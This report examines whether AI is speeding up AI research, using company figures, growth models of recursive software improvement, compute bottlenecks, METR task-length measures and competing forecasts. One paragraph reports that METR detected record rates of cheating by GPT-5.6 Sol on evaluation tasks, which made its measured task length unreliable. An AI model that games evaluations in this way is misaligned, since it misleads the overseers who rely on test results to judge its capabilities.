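Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published by Google in October 2026, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the figures behind this finding. Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The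 share that agents handled almost alone had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

Google also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index had been rising by 0.091 points a month, and after April 1 it rose by 0.118 points a month. That is 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's data are therefore consistent with either no speed-up or a modest one.

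By Amdahl's law, automating most of the code may not speed up research much. If programming takes a third of a project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.4 times faster. An earlier Google result shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one piece of matrix-multiplication code by 23%, but this shortened Gemini's training by only about 1%. That suggests the code took up roughly a twentieth of the training time.

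Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident at the end of November. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building new models was a reason they were being developed faster and performing better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that he wanted people to keep overseeing the process. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026).

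The two accounts are partly compatible. The figures on code changes end in September, and Kavukcuoglu spoke two months later, after three more models had come out. AI could also help a great deal with each release without raising the long-term rate of improvement, particularly if the company used the saved time to release more versions. A 30% speed-up might feel like a major change to the people involved but be too small to detect in a few months of scores.

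The October assessment and Kavukcuoglu's interview are harder to reconcile over Argon. Its score was above Google's trend, which the assessment attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to AI's contribution. If Kavukcuoglu meant to include Argon among the gains, he was contradicting his own company's analysis. The October assessment deserves more weight because it includes measurements, whereas news accounts of the interview give none. But it doesn't settle what happened in November, and a survey of 12 people is imprecise.

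OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

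Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. Using an agent that succeeds 23% of the time makes the work about 1.07 times as fast. The work would be about 1.4 times as fast at a 46% success rate and 3.75 times as fast at 90%. Agents can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on the pace of research, then quickly start to speed it up.

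This calculation assumes that checking catches every mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work which looks finished can still contain errors that take a lot of work to correct, and that more research activity does not prove that science is moving faster. The same caution applies to OpenAI's best-known example. According to The Decoder, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol then trained a smaller model called Luna. OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks, but Sol was running a training process rather than inventing a new one.

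Anthropic reports the fastest change. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* says that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. If those percentages are shares of working time, eliminating 26% of the work would make the whole process 1.35 times as fast, not counting time Claude saves on tasks it shares with people. The percentages come from an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, which has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each. Repeating these ratings would show whether the same few tasks, such as choosing what to study, always stay with people.

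### How much software progress research buys

In the growth model, once machines do all the research, progress accelerates if and only if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of software efficiency. Forethought calls the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort r. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI.

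These values lie on both sides of the threshold of 1. The table shows what they would mean if software efficiency initially took two months to double and doubling the number of machine researchers made progress 1.7 times as fast (λ = 0.75, as before).

| Value of r | Where it comes from | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bottom of Forethought's range | 2.2 times as long | About 340 years |
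| 0.95 | Estimate for OpenAI | 3% longer | 23 months |
| 1.2 | Forethought's central estimate | 8% shorter | 14 months |
| 3.6 | Top of Forethought's range | 31% shorter | 6 months |

Software efficiency would become infinite after about two years if r were 1.2, but never if r were 0.95. Yet a thousandfold gain would take 14 months at 1.2 and 23 months at 0.95, and people would struggle to keep up with either. Unless r is well below 1, the length of the first doubling matters more for a singularity than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

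r would probably not stay fixed through a thousandfold gain, since the easiest improvements are likely to come first. Davidson and Houlden allow for such limits, and guess that software improvements alone would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

All these estimates come from a period when people did the research and computing power kept growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers and how much from their computers. The distinction matters because a runaway in software would have to happen without many new computers.

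### Whether scarce computing power would block the loop

In the estimate for OpenAI, labor has about two thirds of the weight in research and computing power has the rest. If the number of machine researchers grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed, r falls from 0.95 to about 0.64. Under the table's assumptions, each doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain takes almost five years.

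However, better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If the supply of experiments grows in proportion to software efficiency, r goes back to 0.95. Davidson argues that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, which would make a fixed stock of chips less of an obstacle.

Even a real bottleneck may be a loose one. Suppose that thinking and experiments have equal weight in research and that the elasticity of substitution between them is σ, with σ below 1. If the supply of experiments is fixed, unlimited thinking can raise total research effort by a factor of at most

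2^(σ/(1−σ))

Extra thinking can at most double research effort when σ is 0.5, but it can raise effort up to 16-fold when σ is 0.8 and 512-fold when σ is 0.9. All three cases count as bottlenecks in the growth model because each limits how far effort can grow, but only the first would stop AI from transforming the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ are far too uncertain to show which case is closest.

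Evidence from inside AI companies is weaker. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So these researchers valued the agents highly, but they were more willing to lose colleagues than computing power. At Google, Vihan Jain, who leads work on AI self-improvement, said the cycle speeds up once a team asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. If many teams made that choice, it would suggest that AI labor can replace some computing power.

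Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) concludes that it is not clear that the known bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent very rapid gains once AI automates all of AI research. It treats inventing physical technologies as a separate problem, since each may need its own experiments and equipment.

Much of today's progress comes from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. They multiply these to get growth in effective compute of about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. If hardware stopped improving and spending stopped rising, algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as they do now to maintain the overall rate.

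### Computing power and the length of tasks

The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, based on the time a skilled person needs. The usual measure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ask what would happen to that trend if computing power grew more slowly.

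In their model, task length depends on the product of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency depends on experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power grows at a rate g, efficiency eventually grows at r times g, so the product grows at (1 + r)g. A 1% increase in the product adds about 0.45% to task length. With r at 0.95, task length therefore grows at about 0.89g. Halving g would lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 14.

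As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mainly from computation. The results fitted the expected pattern fairly well, although gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. In this projection, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At a required success rate of 80%, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

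These delays are not evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the model rules one out by assumption. It assumes that only computing power limits progress in algorithms, so adding machine researchers would change nothing. When Whitfill and colleagues add human labor to the model, halving the growth of computing power slows the growth of task length by 45% instead of 50%. But they do not let AI supply that labor, so this version also leaves out the feedback in which better AI speeds up AI research.

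Under the model, an early sign of a software runaway might be task length growing faster than computing power can explain. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a task length of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Over those roughly four years, task length doubled about every four and a half months, which is faster than the older trend. Faster spending on computing and new training methods could have caused this growth without much help from AI in the research.

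Cheating now makes measurements of task length unreliable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published results. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. Sol's task length was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At one doubling every seven months, that gap equals more than two and a half years of progress. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement but still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

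### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are predicting different things. The table compares several forecasts from 2026.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
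| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November | AI transforms society | No date, but human and organizational change sets the pace |

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Previously, even the author who expected such researchers soonest gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. It therefore depends on evidence much like the company figures above, which can be interpreted in several ways.

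The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of outside experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). The panelists gave dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. They answered in April and May, before most of this year's AI results in mathematics.

The different definitions explain only some of the gap. A machine could replace AI researchers years before it could outperform good lawyers, managers and teachers, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2050 for the second would be consistent. But AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat most professionals in nearly every office job, and the AI Futures Project and the panel do disagree about when that will happen. Part of the difference comes from the word "every" in the panel's milestone,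 since a single occupation in which AI still lagged would delay it.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, is mainly about AI's effects rather than when AI will gain a particular ability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it would lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The study by Kirgis and colleagues supports this, but not independently, because all three of them also took part in it.

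Other forecasts concern events that may be easier to check. FutureSearch (2026) gives a 31% chance that Google will report, before the end of 2027, that one of its models has crossed a threshold for automating or accelerating AI research. Such a model could exist without Google reporting one, because another company might build it first. In a survey published in October by the company Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months unless governments intervened.

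Experts can consider factors that no test measures, such as future spending, new laws and whether today's failures look easy to fix. Employees of AI companies may also have seen unreleased models. But they work among people who expect rapid progress, and their employers benefit when investors expect it too. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so those records are weak evidence of how well they can forecast events as far off as 2047.

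People can also misjudge AI that they use every day. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have since improved greatly, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions of how much time AI saves them. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning projects to teams with or without AI agents and comparing how long the projects take.
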